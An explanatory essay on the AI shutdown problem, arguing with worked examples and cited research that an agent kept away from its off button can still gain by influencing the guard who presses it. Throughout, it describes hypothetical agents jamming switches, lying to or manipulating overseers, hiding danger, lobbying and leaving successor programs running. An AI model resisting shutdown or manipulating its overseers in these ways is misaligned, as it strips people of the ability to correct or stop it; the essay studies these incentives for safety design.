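# Why putting a shutdown button out of an AI agent's reach does not remove its incentive to control it

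## What is a shutdown mechanism for, and why put it out of the agent's reach?

A shutdown mechanism is a device or procedure for stopping a machine while it is running. An escalator has a red button beside the steps, and refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes the "AI kill switch" of current policy debates as a mechanism of the same kind, which would let an organisation quickly shut down whatever process seems to be causing harm.

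Legislators have begun to write shutdown mechanisms into law. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or something similar. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

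Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable AI agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. The obvious precaution is to put the mechanism out of the agent's reach. This limits what the agent can do, but whether it also changes what the agent has reason to do depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

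### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

An agent is, roughly, a system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave this definition in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and deliberately left open whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The usual way to write down the goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. This sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one.

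Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for failing to deliver it. The robot never drops anything, but there is a one in five chance that somebody in the corridor will switch it off on the way. If it walks straight to the coffee machine, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. It could instead jam its off switch first. That would delay the coffee and lower its value to 9, but the cup would be certain to arrive. The robot therefore jams the switch, because doing so raises its expected utility from 8 to 9.

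The utility function for fetching coffee doesn't mention switches or survival. But suppose finishing the task is worth V, being shut down is worth nothing, the chance of shutdown is p, and disabling the switch reduces utility by c. Then disabling the switch raises the agent's expected utility whenever pV is greater than c. The same reasoning applies to nearly any task that takes time to do.

Omohundro (2007) made this argument about intelligent systems in general in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. His example was a chess robot. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so its utility function gives a very low rating to actions that let this happen, and it will work to prevent them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the same robot to counter roboticists' common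 reassurance to nervous onlookers that one can always unplug the machine.

The coffee example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he wrote that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. This follows from the directive alone and requires no innate wish to live. Russell later argued the point with a toy model in an online debate with other AI researchers, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. In the model, fetching coffee is the only source of reward, a human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The agent's best plan includes pressing that button, however small the chance of being switched off. In the terms used above, c is zero, so any nonzero p is enough.

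Under this inequality, the robot would leave the switch alone if it lost 3 instead of 1 by taking the detour. So the argument establishes a reason to resist, which other considerations may outweigh. It also assumes that the agent maximises something, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much follows about agents with many, mixed goals.

Shutdown has not been a problem with many AI systems. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about the people who could turn it off and no way to stop them. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what those people want. If an agent knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the agent's goals. According to Thornley, such an agent might, for example, disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy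 itself to new servers, or block access to its power source.

### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a design problem. The other two members of the group were Eliezer Yudkowsky, like the first two at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford. They imagined programmers who have already written two utility functions. The first is the normal utility, U_N, a first and possibly flawed attempt to say what the agent should achieve. The second is the shutdown utility, U_S, which rewards stopping safely. The task is to combine the two into a single utility function U for an agent with a shutdown button. "Button" can stand here for any mechanism whose triggering is meant to make the agent stop, and "the press" for the triggering, whoever or whatever brings it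 about. Soares and colleagues set five requirements:

1. After a press, U must give the agent reason to shut down.
2. U must not give the agent reason to prevent the press.
3. U must not give the agent reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. U must give the agent reason to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

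The fifth requirement stops the problem from being trivial, since a machine that never does anything meets the first four. It also matters commercially because, as Thornley points out, if the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, some developers may choose to build useful ones that don't. The fourth requirement covers an agent that shuts down on command while a program it wrote continues the job. The third matters even though the coffee robot has every reason to stay on, because U_S also assigns utility, and if the designer sets it too high, the agent does better by being stopped. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five.

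Later writers have shortened the list. Thornley requires that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests how current AI systems respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task, states the problem more briefly, as building useful agents that do not resist shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause the press, because an agent whose own actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its shutdown. That is a fair point about well-meaning agents, but people want a button for agents whose motives are in doubt, and for those it is less reassuring.

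Soares and colleagues treated shutdown as the crudest form of outside correction. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of such correction, and they set out four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

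The difference between the two lists matters for judging any safeguard, because a button that works every time could still belong to an incorrigible agent, such as one that lies to its programmers so that they see no need to use it. Soares and colleagues said they did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to real agents because of their model. They wanted a small formal case in which to study how to avoid such incentives. Eleven years later, legislators are asking for a literal button or its equivalent.

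### Putting the button out of reach

The simplest place to put a shutdown routine is in the agent's own code, but this is a poor choice if the agent can rewrite that code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why. Suppose programmers add a function that suspends the agent when somebody presses a button, but leave its goal of making paperclips unchanged. When the agent searches for ways to make more paperclips, it will find that it can do so by deleting the function, and it may also find that hiding the deletion helps.

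One proposal is therefore to put the button out of the agent's reach, which here means that no action of the agent can directly press, block or alter it. The goal, as Thornley states it, is a button that always works and always stays under human control, and an agent that always shuts down when the button is pressed. The agent would then shut down whenever people want it to. There are several plausible ways to pursue this goal.

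One way to put a shutdown mechanism out of an agent's reach is to use a physically guarded switch. Somebody cuts the electricity, or the chips themselves have an off switch that no software can override. This is meant to work however clever the agent is, since a program cannot run without power. But in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, and concluded that they could not lawfully do so fast enough. The authorities might have trouble finding the machines running the system, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres going after they lost their connection to the grid.

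The second form is a command that the agent has no permission to alter. Perez explains that when a present-day agent sends an email, the language model only outputs a request, and a separate, conventional program with access to the account carries it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its credentials, close the account or cut the connection, whatever text the model produces. The aim is a stop that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Perez concludes from experiments with current models that instructions and training alone cannot secure this, and that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. People's permissions must also be set correctly. Perez reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

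In the third form, a person holds the button so that shutdown can depend on human judgement. A sensor reacts to the conditions its designers thought of, while a person can react to anything that looks wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials, to order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. But this form only works if the person acts. In another case from Perez, in February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and a marked, working stop button before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later.

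Real arrangements would probably combine these forms, with a person deciding, a protected command carrying the decision, and a power switch as backup to both. Each layer removes some of the agent's options but leaves unchanged the utility function that made them attractive. Soares and colleagues objected to the general approach for this reason, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", partly because an agent smarter than its designers might find a way around limits the designers had thought secure.

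Armstrong had described the difficulty five years earlier, in a short technical report. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motivations nobody fully knows. People would like it to cooperate or, failing that, would like to destroy it before it turns on them. So they wire it with explosives and post a guard in a room with a finger on the detonator, ready to press at the slightest hint of defection. This does not rule out misbehaviour, Armstrong remarks. It means that the AI must first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the human who will press the button, and for a superintelligent AI that would be "merely a slight extra difficulty". The companion post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that the AI will know about the arrangement and allow for it in any plan it makes, either by seizing the detonation system or by deceiving more carefully.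 (Armstrong's own remedy was to make the AI indifferent to the explosion.)

Suppose the engineers bury the explosives in concrete and seal the detonator in a room that the AI cannot enter, by wire or otherwise. This removes two of Armstrong's three targets but leaves the guard. The guard's job is to press the detonator at a hint of defection, which requires watching what the AI does.

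## Why does the incentive remain when the agent cannot touch the button?

The guard has to watch the AI, so anything the AI does in the guard's view can affect the decision to press. The AI might work more cautiously than the task requires, write longer reports, or lie, without going near the detonator. Soares and colleagues built a small mathematical model of an agent with a shutdown button to work out when an agent would gain from such actions.

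### The three-step model

In the model, the agent first takes one action from a finite list. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, and some of its options at this step count as shutting down.

For each first action, the agent estimates how likely the programmers are to press the button afterwards. It plans backwards, working out the best final action if they press and the best one if they don't. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given that it will follow up in this way.

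Code that simply switches the agent from U_N to U_S at the moment of the press would fail like the suspend function in the paperclip example, because the agent would have reason to delete it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes what a more experienced programmer would write instead, a single utility function that stays the same throughout and covers both cases:

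- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S if somebody does

Soares and colleagues begin with this combined function. In its simplest version, U_S equals c if the agent shuts down after a press and a fixed lower number if it does not. After a press, the agent therefore always shuts down and has no reason to delete the routine that lets it do so. This meets the first of the five requirements.

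U_S could use almost any numbers if it were the agent's only utility function. An agent that rates shutting down at 10 and carrying on at 0 makes the same choices as one that rates them at 1010 and 1000. But in the combined function the size of c matters, because the agent compares c with what it could get if left running.

Write v_N(a) for the value of first action a if nobody presses the button, assuming that the agent then takes its best final action. Write p(a) for the probability of a press after a. The expected utility of a is then

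(1 − p(a)) × v_N(a) + p(a) × c

The agent ranks its first actions by this sum alone, which depends on how much an action is worth if work continues and on p(a), the probability of a press after that action. The sum has no term for whether the agent can reach the button. Cutting a wire and calming a nervous guard both lower p(a). If they lower it equally and are worth the same if work continues, the agent has equal reason to do either.

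If the button is out of reach, the agent can't cut the wire as its first action. That would remove the incentive only if none of the remaining first actions changed p(a). Thornley, whose theorems cover a wider class of agents, also defines interference without mentioning access. In his model, the agent tries to prevent the press when it chooses an action that makes the press less likely than leaving the button alone would, and tries to cause the press when it chooses one that makes it more likely.

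The model is an idealisation, since nobody can edit a current AI system's utility function. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the model to textbook exercises about a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth plane. Someone who can't solve those exercises will do worse with a real ball on a real hill. This is a good reason to study the simple case, but it doesn't show how closely any real system resembles it.

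### Setting the value of shutdown too low or too high

Suppose the guard is uneasy and has a 0.5 chance of pressing the button if the AI just does its work. The work is worth 10 if uninterrupted. If the AI spends some of its time reassuring the guard, that value falls to 9 and the chance of a press falls to 0.1. If it alarms the guard instead, the value also falls to 9, but the chance of a press rises to 0.9. The last three columns of the table give the expected utility of each action for three values of c.

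| First action | Value if unpressed | Chance of a press | c = 2 | c = 10 | c = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Reassure the guard | 9 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Alarm the guard | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 17.1 |

If shutting down is worth 2, the AI reassures the guard, because that has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, compared with 6 for carrying on as normal. If shutting down is worth 18, the AI alarms the guard, because that has an expected value of 17.1, compared with 14 for carrying on as normal. If shutting down is worth 10, the AI does neither and carries on as normal.

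Soares and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Their Theorem 1 states that for every action that makes a press less likely but leaves the agent worse off according to U_N, there is a threshold for c below which the agent prefers that action to its default. Theorem 2 states that for every action that makes a press more likely but leaves the agent worse off, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers that action.

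The proof of Theorem 1 compares two expected utilities. Let k be the cost of reassuring the guard, here 1. Let q be the chance of no press if the AI carries on as normal, here 0.5, and let d be the amount by which reassurance raises that chance, here 0.4. Subtracting the expected utility of carrying on from that of reassuring leaves

d × (v_N(reassure) − c) − q × k

The first part is the gain from reassurance, which in a fraction d of cases turns a shutdown worth c into continued work worth v_N(reassure). The second part is the loss, because in a fraction q of cases nobody would have pressed the button anyway and the AI loses k in wasted effort. The gain is larger than the loss whenever c is less than v_N(reassure) − qk/d, which with the numbers above is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4, or 7.75. The same subtraction for the alarming action gives an upper threshold of 10.25.

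Since d is greater than zero, there is always a threshold, though it is very low if the agent must give up a lot to act or if the action barely affects the guard. The theorems therefore establish that c can be too low and can be too high, not that an agent will interfere whatever the value of c. In this example, the programmers are safe if c is anywhere between 7.75 and 10.25.

This safe band extends 2.25 below 10 but only 0.25 above it, because influencing the guard lowers the AI's utility only if the AI stays on. A shutdown is worth c whatever the AI did beforehand. The AI stays on nine times in ten after reassuring the guard but only one time in ten after alarming the guard, so alarming the guard lowers its expected utility much less.

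The band of safe values for c also depends on how much utility the agent loses by influencing the guard. If it loses k, the band runs from 10 − 2.25k to 10 + 0.25k. If reassuring or alarming the guard lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, c must lie between 9.775 and 10.025. For a loss of 0.01, the limits are 9.9775 and 10.0025. If the agent loses nothing, the only safe value is 10, which is the most utility it can get if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues observe that a value near 10 may be good enough while manipulation greatly reduces the agent's utility, but that c must move closer to 10 as this loss shrinks. A more capable agent can presumably write a soothing report with less effort, so its programmers have less room for error in choosing c.

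Some actions that fit Theorem 1 are benign. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. This uses resources and makes a press less likely, just as a lie might. If both actions use the same resources and make a press equally likely, they have the same expected utility.

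*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a simulation that extends the argument from three steps to twenty-five. An agent manages a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At the end of the sixth step, people press a button to stop petrol production, after which the agent loses 2 for each new petrol car. The agent cannot press or block the button, but it can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

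The simulated agent always obeyed the button, switching to electric cars as soon as people pressed it. But at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried, it gave up some production to delay the press. When one act of lobbying delayed the press by at least a step and a half, people never pressed the button within the factory's lifetime. Holtman suggests thinking of the press as a new law against selling petrol cars and of the rewards as profit margins, which would make the agent similar to a firm that obeys the law but lobbies against it.

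Holtman then varied c, which here is the reward for an electric car built after the button press. At 1.5 or below, the agent lobbied to delay the press. At 2.5 or above, it lobbied for an earlier one. At 2, the reward for a petrol car before the press, it didn't lobby. He tried values half a unit apart, so the runs don't show how wide the range without lobbying was. The simulated agent is also a perfect planner that knows how its world works, so the runs check the mathematics but aren't evidence about systems that learn from data.

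### Why a safe value does not stay safe

If the programmers set c to 10, that number is right only while the work is worth 10. Soares and colleagues point out that initial indifference between shutdown and normal operation doesn't help if the agent then wins the lottery. The money lets it achieve much more according to U_N, so it now has an incentive to prevent the button press.

Suppose that, in the example, a windfall raises the value of uninterrupted work from 10 to 30, while influencing the guard still lowers the agent's utility by 1 and has the same effect as before. With c still at 10, carrying on as normal gives an expected utility of 20, and reassuring the guard gives 27.1. The safe band is now 27.75 to 30.25. If a loss instead lowers the value of the work to 4, the band is 1.75 to 4.25. Carrying on then gives 7 and alarming the guard gives 9.3, so the agent has an incentive to cause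 the press. Neither band overlaps the other or the original, so no fixed c is safe in all three situations.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rescaling the two utilities to match can work only "for a single moment", because the agent's options keep changing. The programmers also can't calculate the right number in advance for every situation. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that they would need to foresee the agent's best plan under each utility function. If they could do that, they would hardly need a capable agent to find the plan.

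A forum post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. A useful agent must prefer some ways of carrying on to others, such as finishing a bridge to leaving it half built. If it were indifferent between shutdown and each of these outcomes, it would also have to be indifferent between the finished bridge and the half-built one, which would make it useless as a builder. A fixed value for shutdown therefore can't match every level of success.

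People could wait to choose c until the button is pressed, when everybody can see how well the agent is doing. Holtman warns that the agent would then have an incentive to lobby over this decision too, because the people who choose c are part of its world and a higher c is worth more to it. He credits Armstrong with an alternative in which the agent works out the balance itself when the button is pressed. This is a form of utility indifference and has its own difficulties.

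What people tell the agent can also change its prospects. Thorstad makes this point against Thornley's model, but it applies equally to the model of Soares and colleagues, in which the agent takes its first action before anyone asks it to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that believes this evidence will expect less from carrying on. If the guard's warning lowers v_N from 10 to 4 while c remains at 10, the agent no longer has a reason to keep the guard calm. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would also dislike working against a request. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something but prefers to drop it once told to.

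In the formula, the warning lowers v_N, and respect for people's preferences raises k, which is what the agent loses by interfering. But these effects help only if U_N gives weight to whatever is worrying the guard. If U_N counts only paperclips, a warning that the factory is poisoning the river lowers v_N only as a sign that somebody may soon interrupt production. Such flaws in U_N are a large part of the reason for having a button.

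Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe even after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who predicts the second kind must argue for it. This is a reasonable demand of anyone forecasting catastrophe, but safeguards are also meant for unlikely cases.

### Why penalties do not settle the matter

The programmers could instead leave c alone and add penalties to the utility function for blocking the button, deceiving the guard, and anything else they want to rule out. In the model this works up to a point. Suppose c is 2 and the AI reassures the guard by lying. A penalty of 5 in U_N for lying lowers the value of this action from 9 to 4, and its expected utility from 8.3 to 3.8. Carrying on as normal still gives 6, so the AI stops lying.

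The penalty has made lying less attractive, but a shutdown is still worth 2 and continued work is still worth 10. The AI would therefore gain from any other action that keeps the guard calm and falls outside the programmers' definition of lying. If such an action also lowered the chance of a press to 0.1, it would be worth taking as long as the work was still worth more than about 6.4, so the AI would accept losing more than a third of the value of its work to get around the penalty.

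Soares and colleagues made this objection in general terms. They wrote that penalizing deception and manipulation gives the agent an incentive to search for exotic methods, outside the definition of either, for changing its programmers' beliefs. They considered it a mistake to build a system that looks for ways to harm its programmers, even if the search was certain to find nothing, and thought the programmers should build one that never runs the search.

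Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a similar case, in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. When it plans to administer heroin, they add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every drug on the current list of prohibited substances, it starts to research a new one. They forbid it to drug people at all, so it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans to do it, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After each correction, the AI's best remaining plan closely resembles the one the programmers just excluded.

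According to Arbital, the argument applies only if the AI chooses actions by searching for ones with the right consequences and operates in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. A penalty for playing in the centre works in noughts and crosses because no other square is almost the centre. But an agent has many ways to put a guard at ease, so a penalty on one of them leaves others available.

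A simple rule that penalised everything that makes a button press less likely would also penalise good work, since people seldom stop a machine that is doing well. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The commenter asks whether the AI has done its job or bribed its owner not to press the button. Whoever designs the penalty must settle questions like this before the agent encounters them.

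Developers who train an agent by trial and error have a similar problem, even though they never write a definition. In Thornley's example, they put the agent in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough attempts, it stops blocking access. It may have learned a general aversion to interfering with the button, or it may have learned to avoid only the particular methods that the developers punished. Thornley says nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to tell which.

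He adds that the aversion might be general but too weak. It could be strong enough in every training situation but fail when the agent finds an opportunity much better than any it has seen. The lottery win outweighs a fixed penalty in the same way. If c is 2 and the penalty for lying is 5, the AI starts lying again once uninterrupted work is worth more than 15.5.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because the approach looked doomed. He agreed with the argument but questioned how much it mattered in practice. The argument still matters for the kind of training Thornley describes, in which developers lower the reward for bad behaviour they have thought of or observed.

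Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a better-designed version of the penalty approach. He first proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of problems. In these problems, the agent can switch itself off for a reward of zero or tamper with its own reward, and the reward function mistakenly gives positive scores to catastrophic states. He then replaces the single reward with five terms in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

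The order is enforceable because the task term has an upper limit, which lets Nayebi set the weights so that even the largest possible gain on the task cannot make up for a failure on safety. This deals with Thornley's worry about the strength of the penalty for lying, since a lottery win can no longer outweigh it. Nayebi proves that in a single round where the agent may act, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch working and say only true things.

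This leaves open whether the safety terms cover everything they should. Nayebi shows that if the agent has to learn them from data, its chance of failure in a single round is at most a constant times the errors in what it has learned and in its planning. Reducing those errors then depends on good data and evaluation.

Even an accurately learned safety term can let the agent influence the guard. The truthfulness term gives full marks if every sentence the agent utters is true, so the agent gets full marks whether it tells the guard only true, comforting things or says nothing. If several of these options also score equally on the other safety terms, the agent chooses the one that scores highest on the task term.

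## When does keeping the agent away from the button work?

Sealing the room keeps the AI in the guard example from touching the detonator, but the AI can still influence the guard by choosing which true things to say. Whether this kind of safeguard works depends on which routes to the button remain, and there is an established method for diagramming them.

### Drawing the routes to the button

A causal influence diagram represents a decision as nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. It has a decision node for the agent's choice, a utility node for the number the agent tries to maximize, and ordinary nodes for everything else that matters. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent could benefit from influencing, often without knowing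 any of the numbers.

The diagram for the AI and its guard contains this chain:

AI's action → what the guard sees → guard's decision → button → AI's utility

Two more arrows start at the AI's action. One goes directly to utility, because the work itself has value, and the other goes directly to the button, because the AI might cut the wire. Burying the wire in concrete removes the direct arrow to the button, and thicker concrete removes it more reliably. But concrete of any thickness does not affect the chain that runs through the guard.

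Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, diagram shutdown problems in general in much the same way. The agent's first decision affects whether a human asks it to stop. The agent then decides whether to obey, and that decision affects whether it shuts down. The chain ends in the human's utility because Carey and Everitt want to know whether the human benefits. They separate obeying from shutting down because an agent may have created other agents that carry on without it. The separation also lets them represent a request that cuts the power whatever the agent decides, which is how a button out of reach would work.

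One example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. When the person asks it to stop, it could open a new chat window and continue. It could also steer the conversation so that the person never asks. A power switch beyond the chatbot's control would stop it from continuing in a new window, but would not prevent the steering, which happens before anyone tries to use the switch.

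### What a path does and does not establish

An agent has a control incentive over an event when influencing that event would, taken by itself, raise the agent's expected utility. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the event is a means to utility. They prove that a diagram allows for such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision to the event and on to utility. Without both parts of this path, the agent can't gain anything by influencing the event, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. In the guard's case, such a path runs through what the guard sees, through the guard's decision and through the button.

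Under the theorem, a diagram with such a path "admits" the incentive, which means only that some set of numbers would produce it. To test whether a particular agent has the incentive, Everitt and colleagues start with one of the agent's best plans. They hold the plan's other effects fixed and set the event to what it would have been under a different action. The agent has a control incentive if this changes its expected utility no matter which best plan they start with.

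In the guard example, when shutting down is worth 2, the AI's best plan is to reassure the guard, which gives an expected utility of 8.3. Now suppose the work is still worth 9, as it is under this plan, but the guard presses the button half the time, the way they would if the AI had said nothing. Expected utility falls to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. The difference of 2.8 comes entirely from the AI's influence on the guard, so the AI has a control incentive over the press.

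When shutting down is worth 10, the agent's best plan is to carry on as normal, and its expected utility stays at 10 whether the guard is calm, uneasy or alarmed. The agent has no control incentive, even though the diagram still has all its arrows. So a path from the agent through the button to utility is necessary for the incentive but not sufficient.

When shutting down is worth 9, the AI has a control incentive but still leaves the guard alone. Carrying on gives 9.5 and would give 9.9 if the guard were calm, so the AI would gain from calming the guard if that didn't lower the value of its work. But reassuring the guard lowers that value by 1, so carrying on would then give only 9. The diagram is the same in all three cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't settle subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of two incentives.

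### Benefiting from an event and being able to influence it

Early work on these diagrams did not separate what an agent would like to control from what it can control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" over an event if being able to set that event would let it get more utility. There must be a path from the event to utility, but the agent needs no path to the event. By that definition, a farmer has an incentive to intervene in the weather.

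A year later, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised this definition because it includes events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, and so overstates the incentives that shape the agent's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues keep both ideas under different names. An event has "value of control" for the farmer if the farmer would benefit from setting it. The farmer has a control incentive only if the farmer's actions also affect the event.

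Putting a button out of reach relies on this difference. Once the wire is under concrete and nothing the AI does can affect whether it stays intact, the AI has no control incentive over the wire. This changes what the AI has reason to do, since trying to cut a wire it cannot reach would waste effort. But the AI would still value a broken wire as much as before. If later building work exposed the wire, the incentive would return at once, without any change to the AI's utility function.

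Designers can also leave an agent's access alone and remove what it would gain by using it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could earn more reward by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions. The system has to show the user posts to do its job, so the designers can't solve this by keeping it away from the user.

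Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system can still change the user's opinions, but it no longer gains anything by doing so. This works only if the predictions are based on the user's original opinions and ignore any changes caused by earlier posts.

Either remedy depends on the diagram being accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that somebody has to know the causal relationships, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. They think the relationships are easier to know when they follow from design choices, as when designers decide what a recommender's reward depends on. But leaving out the arrow from an AI to a buried wire assumes that the AI has no physical way to affect the wire, and this has to stay true for as long as the AI runs.

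### The dilemma of the responsive button

The guard can notice misbehaviour only if the AI's action affects what the guard sees, so the designers can't delete that arrow without defeating the guard's purpose. Suppose the AI is doing something dangerous, and the guard presses the button with probability 0.9 on seeing it and 0.1 otherwise. The gap of 0.8 makes the guard useful, but it also gives the AI a reason to hide the danger. If continued work is worth 10 to the AI and a shutdown is worth 2, hiding the danger is worth up to 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. If the guard pressed the button half the time regardless of what it saw, the AI would gain nothing by hiding the danger, but the guard would stop it only by chance.

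If a shutdown button responds to an agent's conduct, the agent can influence the button through that conduct even when the button is out of reach. Making the button ignore the agent's conduct would prevent this, but the button then couldn't stop misbehaviour when it occurs.

An agent's incentive to prevent shutdown would be harmless if the agent could appear safe only by being safe. Some industrial triggers come close to this. If the danger in a chemical plant is heat, and a reliable sensor stops the process above a certain temperature, a controller can avoid the stop only by keeping the plant cool, so the incentive to avoid it is also an incentive to do the job properly. A sensor can rarely measure an AI agent's misbehaviour, so people have to judge it from indirect signs.

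Carey and Everitt require the human to be vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given the available information, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value for the human than stopping it. Keeping the agent away from the button can still fail even if the human is vigilant and the agent is obedient. The agent could make itself indispensable, so that stopping it would do great damage, and a vigilant human would then be right to leave it running. Better information would not help, because the human would not be mistaken about anything.

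They therefore add a condition they call caution: the expected value of shutting the agent down must never fall below a neutral level, which they set at zero. They prove that an agent that obeys, is cautious and ensures that the human stays vigilant has an expected value of at least zero for the human. This guarantee is useful, but they acknowledge that it holds only for a particular agent paired with a particular human and requires constant supervision. It also allows some manipulation if the agent does enough good to make up for it, as in their example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

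Real overseers fall well short of this standard. Perez reviews research on human supervision and finds that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. In sabotage exercises, AI models succeeded as much because their evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because of their own skill. Perez considers the most important experimental finding for the law to be that a system can manipulate the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it.

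### Cases in which distance is enough

In several situations, an agent that cannot reach the button has no reason, or not enough reason, to influence whether someone presses it.

One is a press that depends only on a random event or a clock. The probability of a press is then the same after every action. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the AI stops, and shutting down is worth 2. Carrying on gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while reassuring or alarming the guard gives 5.5, because either lowers the value of the work and neither affects the coin. If shutting down is worth 18, the figures are 14 and 13.5. The AI carries on as normal whatever number the designers choose for shutdown, so they no longer have to get that number right. (Armstrong's scheme for making an AI indifferent to its detonator also uses a random event, though for another purpose.)

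A button like this has some use because a machine that stops every midnight can't do damage for more than a day at a time, and people can inspect it while it is off. But if somebody then decides whether to switch it back on, and the agent's utility depends on what it does the next day, that person has the same role as the guard. The agent can influence the decision through what it leaves for people to inspect. An agent that pursues only U_N and expects to stop at midnight also has reason to leave behind another program that continues its work, so Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement, on successor agents, needs separate attention even when nobody can influence the press.

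Keeping the button out of reach also works if the agent, like the game-playing program MuZero, is too weak to influence people. Soares and colleagues think the problem appears only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as manipulating its programmers.

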